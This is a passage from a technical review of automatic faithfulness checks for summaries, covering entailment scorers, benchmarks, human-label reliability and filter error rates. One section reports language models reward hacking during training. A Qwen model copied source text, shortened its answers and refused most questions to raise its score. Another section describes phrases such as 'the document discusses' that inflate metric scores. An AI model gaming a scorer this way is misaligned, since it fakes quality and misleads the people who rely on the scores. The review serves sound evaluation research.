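Ye and colleagues measured the results with AlignScore, which was not used in training. On XSum, AlignScore rose from 61.9 to 86.6 for BART, but only from 86.1 to 88.7 for Llama 3.2 and from 82.5 to 83.2 for a small DeepSeek model. Training on one metric alone lowered AlignScore in 13 of 32 tests, while training on both metrics with the disagreement filter raised it in all 16 tests.

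GPT-4o-mini then compared the summaries for overall quality, including how informative they were. It chose the starting model's summaries more often in seven of eight comparisons, by up to 61% to 39%, and its explanations tended to cite greater detail. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their summaries leave out details to reduce the risk of error, so the trade-off that Roit and colleagues found remains.

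### Raising the score without a better summary

Suppose a summary of the Mill Lane article says that the council closed the bridge after inspectors found cracks in three supports, when the article says two. Correcting the number should raise the forward score. So could any of these changes:

| Method | Summary |
|---|---|
| Copying | The council closed Mill Lane bridge on Monday. |
| Saying less | Mill Lane bridge has closed. |
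| Vagueness | Inspectors found problems with a bridge. |
| An added phrase | The council closed Mill Lane bridge after inspectors found cracks in three supports. The document discusses. |

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, show why copying pays. They studied long answers to questions, written from supplied passages, with a reward equal to the share of sentences that the passages support. Let ρ be the share of sentences the model copies, s_c the share of copied sentences that are supported, and s_a the same share for sentences the model writes itself. Then

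**reward = s_a + ρ · (s_c − s_a)**

Copied sentences are more often supported, so the reward rises with ρ even if the model's own writing never improves. In one collection of human judgements, 98.1% of copied sentences were supported, compared with 87.8% of the others. At those rates, an answer with a quarter of its sentences copied would score 90.4% on average, and a fully copied answer would score 98.1%.

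A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model quickly learned to exploit this during training, as the table shows for one set of questions. An empty sentence is one that the question alone supports, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song.

| Training | Reward | Text copied | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Answers containing the correct facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
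| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward alone | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| Reward with a KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| Reward with a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

Every trained version earned a higher reward than the untrained model but gave worse answers. The KL penalty stopped the extra copying, but the answers became shorter and less informative. The copying penalty made the model refuse to answer most questions. These models were answering questions, and a summariser has less reason to refuse, but the formula does not depend on the task.

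Some scorers are themselves biased towards copying. *Where did you get that?* (2025), a study of how to trace summaries to their sources, found that SummaC consistently scored copied summaries higher than reworded ones, whose sentences often combine several source sentences.

A longer answer can also lack useful content. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes a model trained to make a larger share of its claims correct. That share rose by 24.7 percentage points and the answers contained more supported claims, but they won only 43.5% of comparisons with the original model's answers. Some of the facts were not very relevant to the question.

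### Phrases that sway the scorer

Copied, short and vague summaries are at least faithful, but an added phrase can raise an unfaithful summary's score without fixing the error. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, looked for such phrases by collecting word pairs common in high-scoring summaries. They found, for example, the fragment "the document discusses".

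They tested it on six metrics. The fragment, submitted in place of a summary, scored more than 0.2 higher than the real summaries on four trained metrics (SummaC-Conv, AlignScore, MiniCheck and UniEval). Adding such phrases to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting its errors did. In an example they chose for its large effect, MiniCheck gave 0.005 to a false claim that water has a "structural memory", and 0.49 to the same claim followed by the fragment.

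Two further tests suggest that the metrics depend heavily on surface features. Ramprasad and Wallace trained a simple classifier on features such as word overlap, then grouped summaries by whether it predicted the human verdict correctly. All six metrics did worse on the summaries the classifier got wrong, and SummaC-Conv's results dropped sharply. In the second test, SummaC-Conv's score did not rise when people corrected a summary's errors, but harmless rewording did change it. Adding random sentences from the source to an unfaithful summary raised most metrics' scores at least as much as correcting it did.

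GPT-4o-mini, which received only an instruction to rate consistency, gave nearly the same ratings when the phrases were added and reliably rated corrected summaries higher. But when the source contradicted common knowledge, it rated a true but unsupported summary above a faithful one in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the source was accurate.

People chose these phrases, and none of the training experiments above reports a summariser that learned to use one. A KL penalty would make that less likely, because the starting model would rarely write "The document discusses." But if a meaningless fragment changes the score, other, more natural wording probably does too, and a summariser can learn to use that wording during training without anyone noticing.

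### Why re-ranking is safer

Choosing the best of N candidates, known in language model research as best-of-N sampling, is a weaker form of the same optimisation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, warns that a flawed scorer can mislead this method too. However, a summary can be selected only if the summariser writes it. If the summariser writes a given summary with probability *q*, the chance that it appears among N candidates is at most N · *q*. With 16 candidates, a strange summary that turns up once in 10,000 tries has at most a 16 in 10,000 chance of being selected. Reinforcement learning has no such limit and can make the same summary the usual output.

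The protection weakens as the number of candidates, N, grows. Suppose one summary in 200 is bad but scores higher than any good one. The chance of selecting such a summary is 2.5% with 5 candidates, 39% with 100, and 99% with 1,000. Good summaries also become more likely to appear as N grows, so quality can rise at first and then fall, a pattern that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports from earlier experiments. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that reward hacking sets in when N is large, and results showing that best-of-N sampling approaches reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

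### Measuring the gain with something else

A re-ranker always improves the score it selects by, even if the score is pure noise. If 77 summaries are equally good and their scores differ only by random, normally distributed errors, the winner will score about 2.4 standard deviations above the average. The winner's score therefore can't show whether the re-ranker chose a better summary.

Akani, Favre and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing named entity hallucination risk to ensure faithful summary generation*, used BART to generate 77 candidate summaries per article. They measured risk as the percentage of names and numbers in a summary that do not occur in the article. Their method keeps the candidates with the lowest risk and picks the most probable of these. On XSum, the average risk was 27.7% with ordinary beam search and 6.9% with their method. On CNN/DailyMail, it fell from 0.5% to 0.003%.

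These large reductions mostly show that the method works as designed. Among 77 candidates, there is usually one whose names nearly all appear in the article. The risk measure is reasonable, since annotators found that 71% of the names missing from an article were hallucinations. But they also found that summaries used about 10% of the names from the article incorrectly, and the measure can't detect those errors.

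Akani and colleagues also had two people check the names and numbers in summaries of ten XSum articles. After discussion, the annotators agreed that 61.7% were correct with the new method, compared with 48.7% for beam search. Before the discussion, one had found an improvement of ten points and the other none. The method may well help, but ten articles are too few to establish that. In the selected summaries, 38% of the names and numbers were still wrong, far more than one would expect from a risk of 6.9%.

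A second faithfulness metric can detect a summary that exploits a quirk of the first, provided the two metrics don't share that quirk. It can't detect copying or brevity, because copied and very short summaries really are faithful, and people would judge them faithful too. A developer also has to track length, copying and coverage, or ask people which summaries they would rather read. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) compared systems only with others that copied to the same degree, and found no consistent gain from several methods that had been reported to improve faithfulness.

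### Making the score harder to game

The simplest defence against copying is to penalise it. Sahitaj, Kolanowski and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Articles to Premises* when they evaluated sentences that language models had rewritten to make sense out of context. They multiplied the entailment probability by one minus the share of the rewrite's words that came from the original sentence. One model's near-copies scored 0.91 on entailment alone, the highest of six models, but 0.03 with the penalty. Another model, which changed the sentences more, scored 0.76 without the penalty and 0.19 with it.

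The formula would penalize copying too heavily in summaries. "The council closed Mill Lane bridge on Monday" is a good first sentence for a summary, but it would score zero because every word comes from the article. Sahitaj and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with sentences that needed no rewriting. A penalty is also easy to evade in other ways, as the refusals in Pham and colleagues' experiment show.

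Their own remedy gives a sentence credit only if the model wrote it, it says more than the question does, and the passages support it. Training then compares single sentences instead of whole answers, so that a copied sentence gains nothing from appearing in a good answer. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, the error rate of the models' own sentences fell by a median of 38%, according to a judge not used in training, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. In a smaller test without automatic scorers, annotators found 24.8% of sentences unsupported after training, down from 33.2% before. However, the remedy counts a close paraphrase as the model's own writing, and the trained models refused to answer less often even when the passages did not contain the answer.

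A completeness score is needed to discourage short, vague summaries. *SUMONE* (2026), which trains a summariser for the memory of AI agents, hides part of a conversation and rewards a summary if a model can use it to reconstruct the hidden part. The reward adds precision and recall, then subtracts a penalty for length, because a summary that kept everything would otherwise score best. Completeness is no safer than entailment as the only target. In *MaxIM* (2026), a summariser trained only to keep enough information produced contradictions in 6.48% of cases on one set of conversations, up from 4.27%.

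How completeness is measured also matters. When *Learning to Reason for Factuality* added a reward for the number of supported claims, the model padded its answers with general facts and won 36.9% of comparisons. With a reward for relevance, the answers won 54.4%, and precision was still 23.1 points above the original model's. For summaries, this favours measuring completeness against a list of key facts over counting claims.

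Using several scorers helps if they have different weaknesses. Ye and colleagues' disagreement filter combined an entailment metric with a similarity metric, and it beat training on either one alone in 15 of 16 tests. *From Curiosity to Caution* reports that ensembles of scorers reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Experiments by Ramprasad and Wallace suggest one reason, since the same meaningless fragment raised the scores of four metrics. If a developer combined those four, all of them would give the wrong summary a higher score. A language model added as a judge would probably catch the fragment, but it might accept a true statement that is not in the source.

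## How well entailment scores agree with human judges

An entailment score is useful for choosing summaries or training a summariser only to the extent that it agrees with people who have read the source. The 0.431 correlation reported in 2020 came from one-sentence news summaries written by systems that are now long out of date. More recent studies compare automatic checks with human judgements of text from large language models, and some have found mistakes in the human judgements.

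### A test on clinical trials

*Faithful by Design*, from July 2026, covers 200 completed trials of treatments for cancer, mental illness and type 2 diabetes. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised each trial for doctors, for patients and for the payers who decide which treatments to cover. This produced 1,800 summaries, and a second round with research abstracts added to the prompts produced another 1,800. A small NLI model, DeBERTa-v3-small, tested each summary sentence against the trial record. The main measure was the average entailment probability of a summary's sentences.

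One annotator rated 51 of the first-round summaries from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful) on six points, including the accuracy of numbers, the coverage of outcomes and the absence of unsupported claims. Average entailment had a Spearman correlation of 0.304 with the combined ratings (p = 0.030). The other two measures, average contradiction and the share of sentences with an entailment probability above 0.5, did worse. Unsupported claims were the most serious problem, with a mean rating of 1.55. Average entailment had a correlation of −0.058 with the ratings on this point, so it did not help identify unsupported claims, which a hallucination filter is meant to catch.

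A sample of 51 can show that a relation probably exists, but it is too small to measure its strength precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.304 runs from 0.03 to 0.53, so the true correlation could be close to zero or higher than the 2020 figure. The evidence that a relation exists is also weaker than p = 0.030 suggests, because 0.304 was the best result of three measures. A standard correction for three tests would raise p to 0.09.

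The finding on unsupported claims is more informative. The same method gives an interval of about −0.33 to 0.22, which makes a strong positive correlation unlikely for this NLI model and this annotator. A second annotator might have rated the summaries differently, but nobody measured how much ratings vary between annotators.

The problem probably lies more with this NLI model than with the nature of entailment, which is the paper's explanation. The model had to compare single sentences with a whole trial record, and its average scores for the three summarisers were only 0.16 to 0.25, so it apparently gave low scores even to sentences that had some support. The paper argues that a plausible claim can score normally as long as it doesn't contradict the record, but such a claim is neutral, and a good NLI model should give it a low entailment probability.

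One of the correlations seems to have the wrong sign. Average contradiction correlated positively with the ratings for balanced reporting, with an interval of 0.22 to 0.66. Since 3 is the best rating, summaries with more apparent contradictions were rated as more balanced, unless the sign was reversed somewhere in the analysis. The paper presents the result as evidence that contradiction scores detect one-sided reporting, which would require a negative correlation.

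Adding research abstracts to the prompts raised average entailment by 0.0125, a small but statistically significant change across 1,800 pairs of summaries (p < 0.0001). This increase doesn't show that unsupported claims became rarer, because the entailment score didn't track how often they occurred.

### Current results on single claims

Much larger collections of human labels exist for individual claims. LLM-AggreFact combines 11 datasets of documents, claims about them and labels for whether the document supports each claim. It is based on the ten datasets in the MiniCheck tests. According to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, expert annotators labelled all the datasets. The test set has 29,320 claims, of which 6,488 are unsupported. A checker's overall score is its average balanced accuracy across the 11 datasets.

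Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, give the standings on 15 November 2026 and compare them with their own commercial system, which combines the answers of three language models. The top five on the public list are all decision models, which choose from a fixed set of answers and return a probability for each without writing text. An NLI model does much the same, but the largest decision models here have 27 billion parameters, about 80 times as many as the BERT model of 2020.

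Most of the 11 datasets contain answers to questions or other kinds of text, and only four consist entirely of summaries. The third column below is the average for those four.

| System | All 11 datasets | Four summary datasets | CNN/DailyMail summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 79.5% | 76.6% | 76.5% |
| Nimble-v4-max | 79.5% | 75.5% | 67.6% |
| Clef | 79.0% | 74.9% | 67.3% |
| Decider v1.2 | 78.7% | 74.0% | 65.5% |
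| Jev 1.13.0 | 78.7% | 75.2% | 67.2% |
| d1-ultra | 78.5% | 74.0% | 63.9% |

The order of these six systems means little because their averages all lie within about one point, while the 95% interval for GauntletScore's average is about two points wide. Progress has also been slow. Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke MiniCheck* gives 77.4% for a 7-billion-parameter checker that once led the list, which is only two points below the current best.

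The CNN/DailyMail results are the most relevant to choosing summaries because each "claim" is a whole summary of several sentences, often with a single wrong detail. One of GauntletScore's decision models accepted 97% of the faithful summaries but caught only 21 of the 57 unfaithful ones. GauntletScore, which checks a summary one sentence at a time, caught 33. This supports splitting summaries into sentences, although 57 is a small sample and the interval for GauntletScore's 76.5% runs from 69.8% to 83.0%.

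### Decision models and general models make different mistakes

A developer can also ask a general language model whether the source supports a summary. The latest comparisons find hardly any difference in balanced accuracy between a general model and a good decision model. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compares the decision model Jev with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. Jev had a balanced accuracy of 73.3% and Astra 73.8%, but Astra cost 187 times as much. Jev accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims, while Astra accepted only 14.1%.

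Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, found a sharper contrast on 2,675 responses from RAGTruth, which covers summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of structured data. Hobbs and Hinson's comparison, on a sample of 2,992 claims, points the same way:

| Data | Checker | Faithful text accepted | Unfaithful text caught | Balanced accuracy |
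|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Perplexity's Decider | 96.8% | 68.5% | 82.7% |
| RAGTruth | Jev | 85.6% | 79.4% | 82.5% |
| RAGTruth | GPT-6 Sol | 71.2% | 94.1% | 82.7% |
| LLM-AggreFact sample | First decision model | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| LLM-AggreFact sample | Second decision model | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| LLM-AggreFact sample | General model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |

In all three studies, the general model was stricter. This may be partly due to each checker's threshold, since a developer could make Decider stricter by requiring a higher probability of support. General models don't always allow this adjustment. OpenAI's interface for Astra doesn't return the probabilities of its answers, so Do Rosario and Atef got only a verdict for each claim. This limits re-ranking, because if four of five candidates pass, the verdicts can't be used to choose among the four.

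### Why scores fall on newer summaries

Checkers that did well on summaries from older systems have often done worse on summaries from language models. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, using four sets of summaries labeled by humans. Fine-tuned versions of T5, BART and PEGASUS wrote the summaries in the first set, language models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 wrote those in the second and third, and ten newer models wrote those in the fourth, FaithBench. The table gives each checker's balanced accuracy when it judged the whole summary at once.

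| Checker | Older systems | RAGTruth summaries | TofuEval meetings | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore, 355 million parameters | 72.7% | 52.8% | 57.4% | 50.3% |
| MiniCheck, 355 million | 74.2% | 66.3% | 54.4% | 55.0% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck, 7 billion | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 83.2% | 75.6% | 63.3% |

The two smallest checkers scored 8 to 20 points lower on RAGTruth and TofuEval than on the older summaries. Bespoke-MiniCheck scored about the same and GPT-4o scored higher, so the newer summaries are not harder for every checker. One likely reason for the drop is that language models reword the source more, which hurts a checker that relies on shared wording. Another is that a single wrong detail is easy to miss in a long, otherwise accurate summary. When Tamber and colleagues split the summaries into claims,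 AlignScore rose from 52.8% to 67.9% on RAGTruth, and MiniCheck rose from 54.4% to 67.6% on TofuEval. But AlignScore didn't improve on TofuEval, so length can't be the only problem.

Agreement also depends on the kind of text, so testing a model only on answers to questions can overstate how well it will do on summaries. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a check of a larger MiniCheck model on 120 RAGTruth responses. Its ROC AUC was 0.950 on answers to questions, but only 0.708 and 0.723 on the other two tasks, one of which is summarisation.

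Every checker did badly on FaithBench, partly because of how Bao and colleagues chose the material. They ran five popular detectors on language models' summaries and kept passages for which the detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. When two checkers disagree about a summary, one of them must be wrong, so on a set made up entirely of such summaries the two would average exactly 50% accuracy, however good they were elsewhere. FaithBench is less extreme than that, but GPT-4o was one of the five detectors, so this selection lowers its score.

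The published version has 750 summaries of 75 passages. Eleven annotators, mostly specialists in hallucination detection, marked the unsupported parts and noted their reasons. A method that has GPT-4o check a summary claim by claim had the best balanced accuracy, 62.3%, while three versions of MiniCheck scored between 50.1% and 55.2%. These figures are a little lower than Tamber and colleagues' partly because they include the borderline cases. For nine of 13 detectors, more than 70% of the mistakes were clear hallucinations that the detector accepted. The results show that detectors often err on difficult summaries, but they can't be used to estimate how often detectors would err on ordinary ones.

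When Tamber and colleagues showed o3-mini the nine other summaries of a passage with the annotators' labels, its balanced accuracy rose to 84.0%, from at most 68.8% without them. Showing labelled summaries is useful for comparing summarisers on a fixed set of articles, but a new document has none.

### Answers with known errors

Another way to test a checker is to plant errors and see whether its scores fall as the errors accumulate. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, using 100 questions from Google searches and their reference answers from Wikipedia. A language model paraphrased each answer, then altered it in four steps, changing more facts each time. In one example, the date of the Declaration of Independence changes from 4 July 1776 to 5 August 1776, then to 1781, and by the last version the colonies gain independence from Spain. The paper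 appeared in September 2026, but its experiments are from 2025.

Six open language models rated the answers against the reference. The rival method used a language model to split texts into claims and an NLI model to test them, then combined precision and recall. This two-way check suits the task because an answer should contain the same facts as its reference.

The measure was Kendall's tau, which compares how many pairs are in the right order with how many are in the wrong order. The values are negative because scores should fall as errors increase. Ignoring the sign, 1 means a perfect order and 0 means no relation. The judges reached 0.70 to 0.86, and the NLI method reached 0.94 to 0.96. Llama 3.3 70B reached 0.86 as a judge, while the NLI method reached 0.94 when Llama only split the text for it. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.86 means 93% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.94 means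 97%.

This is the best result for entailment in these comparisons, but the test was easier than choosing a summary. Each step changed several facts, and the last version kept only about a fifth of the original facts. Two good summaries, by contrast, may differ in one number. The reference was also a short paragraph with the same content as the answer, so the checker didn't have to search a long document or decide which omissions mattered. The judges were much weaker than GPT-6.

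### How reliable the human labels are

All the accuracy figures above assume that the human labels are correct. A summary is usually defined as unfaithful if even one sentence is unsupported, but annotators may not apply this rule so strictly. *Averaging Bias* (August 2026) tests whether they instead accept a summary when most of it is right.

The four benchmarks have only one label per summary, so the researchers had five open language models judge every sentence. They then combined the verdicts for each summary by taking the minimum, which follows the definition, and by taking the mean. If annotators apply the definition, their labels should correlate better with the minimum than with the mean.

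On two benchmarks, the labels correlated better with the mean than with the minimum for all five models, by up to 0.12. On the other two, this was true for only three of the five. A model's own mistakes could also produce this pattern, because they affect the minimum more than the mean. The researchers calculated how many mistakes would make the comparison misleading, and in a manual check of 492 sentences, every model made fewer.

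They also looked for summaries that people had labelled faithful although all five models rejected at least one sentence. These made up 2%, 7%, 14% and 40% of the summaries labelled faithful in the four benchmarks. A reviewer examined 78 of the rejected sentences and found that 61 (78%) were unfaithful. In the HaluEval benchmark, some of the confirmed errors were scraps of website text in the CNN/DailyMail reference summaries. Those are faults in the data more than mistakes by annotators, so the evidence about annotators is strongest for the benchmark with the 40% rate, a mixture of summaries from outside CNN/DailyMail.

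Laban and colleagues found that SummaC worked better with the mean than with the minimum. Noise in the NLI model is one explanation, but if the labels partly follow the mean, some of that advantage may come from the labels. A developer who wants to exclude every unsupported sentence could then pick the wrong rule by trusting the benchmark.

Human judges also disagree with each other. *Trust but Verify* (Lamsiyah, Nourbakhsh and Schommer, 2025), a survey of more than 40 studies, reports persistently low agreement on faithfulness, especially for summaries that reword their source heavily. In one well-known collection, expert ratings did not correlate with crowdworker ratings.

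Specialists also have trouble agreeing. On FaithBench, agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.749 for clear cases and 0.582 when the annotators also had to separate out questionable ones. Those figures were measured after the annotators had discussed their differences. In the first round, when they worked alone, agreement was sometimes as low as zero. Discussion can correct oversights, but the annotators' judgments are no longer independent afterward.

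Other low figures should be read with more care. In the altered-answers study, two evaluators compared the language model's alterations with an expert's, and their agreement had a kappa of only 0.113. They gave the same verdict on 41 of 80 pairs, usually that both versions were good, but kappa discounts agreement on the most common answer. The figure also measures agreement on which alteration was better made, not on whether a text is faithful. Gharsallah and colleagues cite a more directly relevant result from TRUE, an older benchmark. Its makers re-examined 80 cases that their three best metrics had all got wrong and found that the human label was wrong in 35 of them.

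Wrong labels limit how high measured accuracy can go. If 10% of the labels of each kind are wrong at random, a perfect checker scores 90%, and one that is right 81% of the time scores about 75%. Published figures may therefore understate accuracy. Averaging bias, by contrast, systematically favors checkers that overlook a single bad sentence, so it can make a lenient checker look better than it is.

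### Agreement across a dataset and order within one source

A high correlation with human ratings across a dataset wouldn't show that a score is useful for choosing among summaries of one document, even if the ratings were perfect. The correlation is computed over summaries of different documents, while a re-ranker compares only summaries of the same one. Some documents are easier to summarise than others, and a score that reflects this will correlate with human ratings even if it doesn't separate good candidates from bad ones.

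In this invented example, three documents have three candidates each, and people have rated how much of each candidate is faithful:

| Document | Human ratings of candidates A, B and C | Entailment scores of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Short notice about a bridge | 95, 90, 85 | 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 |
| Council report | 75, 70, 65 | 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 |
| Court judgment | 55, 50, 45 | 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 |

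Across all nine summaries the Spearman correlation is 0.80. Yet a re-ranker would choose candidate C every time, which is always the worst.

Pooled scores can also mislead on real data. Jev's balanced accuracy was 79.3% when Do Rosario and Atef pooled all 495 claims, but 73.3% when they computed it for each dataset and averaged the results. The share of supported claims varies from 7 of 45 in one dataset to 41 of 45 in another. Suppose a program accepted every claim from the six datasets where most claims are supported and rejected every claim from the other five, without reading any of them. The published counts imply that its pooled balanced accuracy would be 78.6%, almost the same as Jev's, but its average across datasets would be 50%.

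LLM-AggreFact avoids this problem by averaging over datasets, but each dataset still mixes many documents. The 51 ratings of clinical-trial summaries also mix trials, summarisers and audiences. The correlation there is 0.304, but entailment scores could be much better or much worse than that at choosing among summaries of one trial.

The error can also go in the other direction. In the BUMP experiments, BARTScore ordered pairs of summaries very well but was poor at separating good summaries from bad ones across articles. To judge a re-ranker, a developer needs several labelled candidates per document and should count how often the score picks a faithful one when the candidates include both faithful and unfaithful summaries. Falke and colleagues did this in 2019 with 107 articles. FaithBench has ten labelled summaries of each passage, so it could support the same test, but its published detector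 scores pool all the passages.

### What a filter lets through

A filter does depend on accuracy across documents, and also on how many candidates are unfaithful to begin with. On the four summary datasets in LLM-AggreFact, the leading systems have balanced accuracies of about 75%. Suppose a check is right 75% of the time on both faithful and unfaithful summaries, and 2,000 candidates arrive:

| | 20% unfaithful | 5% unfaithful |
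|---|---|---|
| Faithful candidates | 1,600 | 1,900 |
| of these, accepted | 1,200 | 1,425 |
| of these, rejected | 400 | 475 |
| Unfaithful candidates | 400 | 100 |
| of these, accepted | 100 | 25 |
| of these, rejected | 300 | 75 |
| Unfaithful share of accepted | 100/1,300 = 7.7% | 25/1,450 = 1.7% |
| Faithful share of rejected | 400/700 = 57% | 475/550 = 86% |

The filter removes three quarters of the unfaithful summaries, whether 20% or 5% of all summaries are unfaithful. But more than half of the summaries it rejects are faithful when the rate is 20%, and six out of seven are when it is 5%. The share of wrong rejections rises as the summariser improves, even though the check itself hasn't changed.

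In general, let *u* be the share of candidates that are unfaithful, *a* the share of faithful ones the check accepts, and *c* the share of unfaithful ones it catches. Then

**unfaithful share of accepted = u(1 − c) / [u(1 − c) + (1 − u)a]**

**faithful share of rejected = (1 − u)(1 − a) / [(1 − u)(1 − a) + uc]**

Current summarisers seem to fall mostly between the two cases. On a leaderboard that Hobbs and Hinson cite, 6.5% to 19.2% of the summaries by the latest OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI models contained hallucinations in October 2026. Vectara, which runs the leaderboard, counts hallucinations with its own checker, so these rates include the checker's mistakes.

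Two checks with the same balanced accuracy can make very different filters. Putting Liu and colleagues' RAGTruth results into the formulas gives:

| Check | Unfaithful share of accepted, if 20% are unfaithful | Faithful share of rejected, if 20% are unfaithful | Unfaithful share of accepted, if 5% are unfaithful | Faithful share of rejected, if 5% are unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's Decider | 7.5% | 16% | 1.7% | 47% |
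| GPT-6 Sol | 2.0% | 55% | 0.4% | 85% |

Decider would accept more than five times as many unfaithful summaries as GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6 Sol would reject 29% of the faithful ones, compared with 3% for Decider. Which is better depends on whether accepting an invented fact is worse than discarding a faithful summary, which balanced accuracy doesn't measure.

The formulas assume that a check catches the same share of errors whoever wrote the summary. This is probably too optimistic for a good summariser, because its few remaining errors tend to be harder to spot. For example, about 10% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries in LLM-AggreFact (57) are unfaithful. The decision model caught 21 of these, so it would leave 36 among about 524 accepted summaries, or 6.9%. GauntletScore would leave 24 among 500, or 4.8%, but 25 of the 58 summaries it rejected were faithful.
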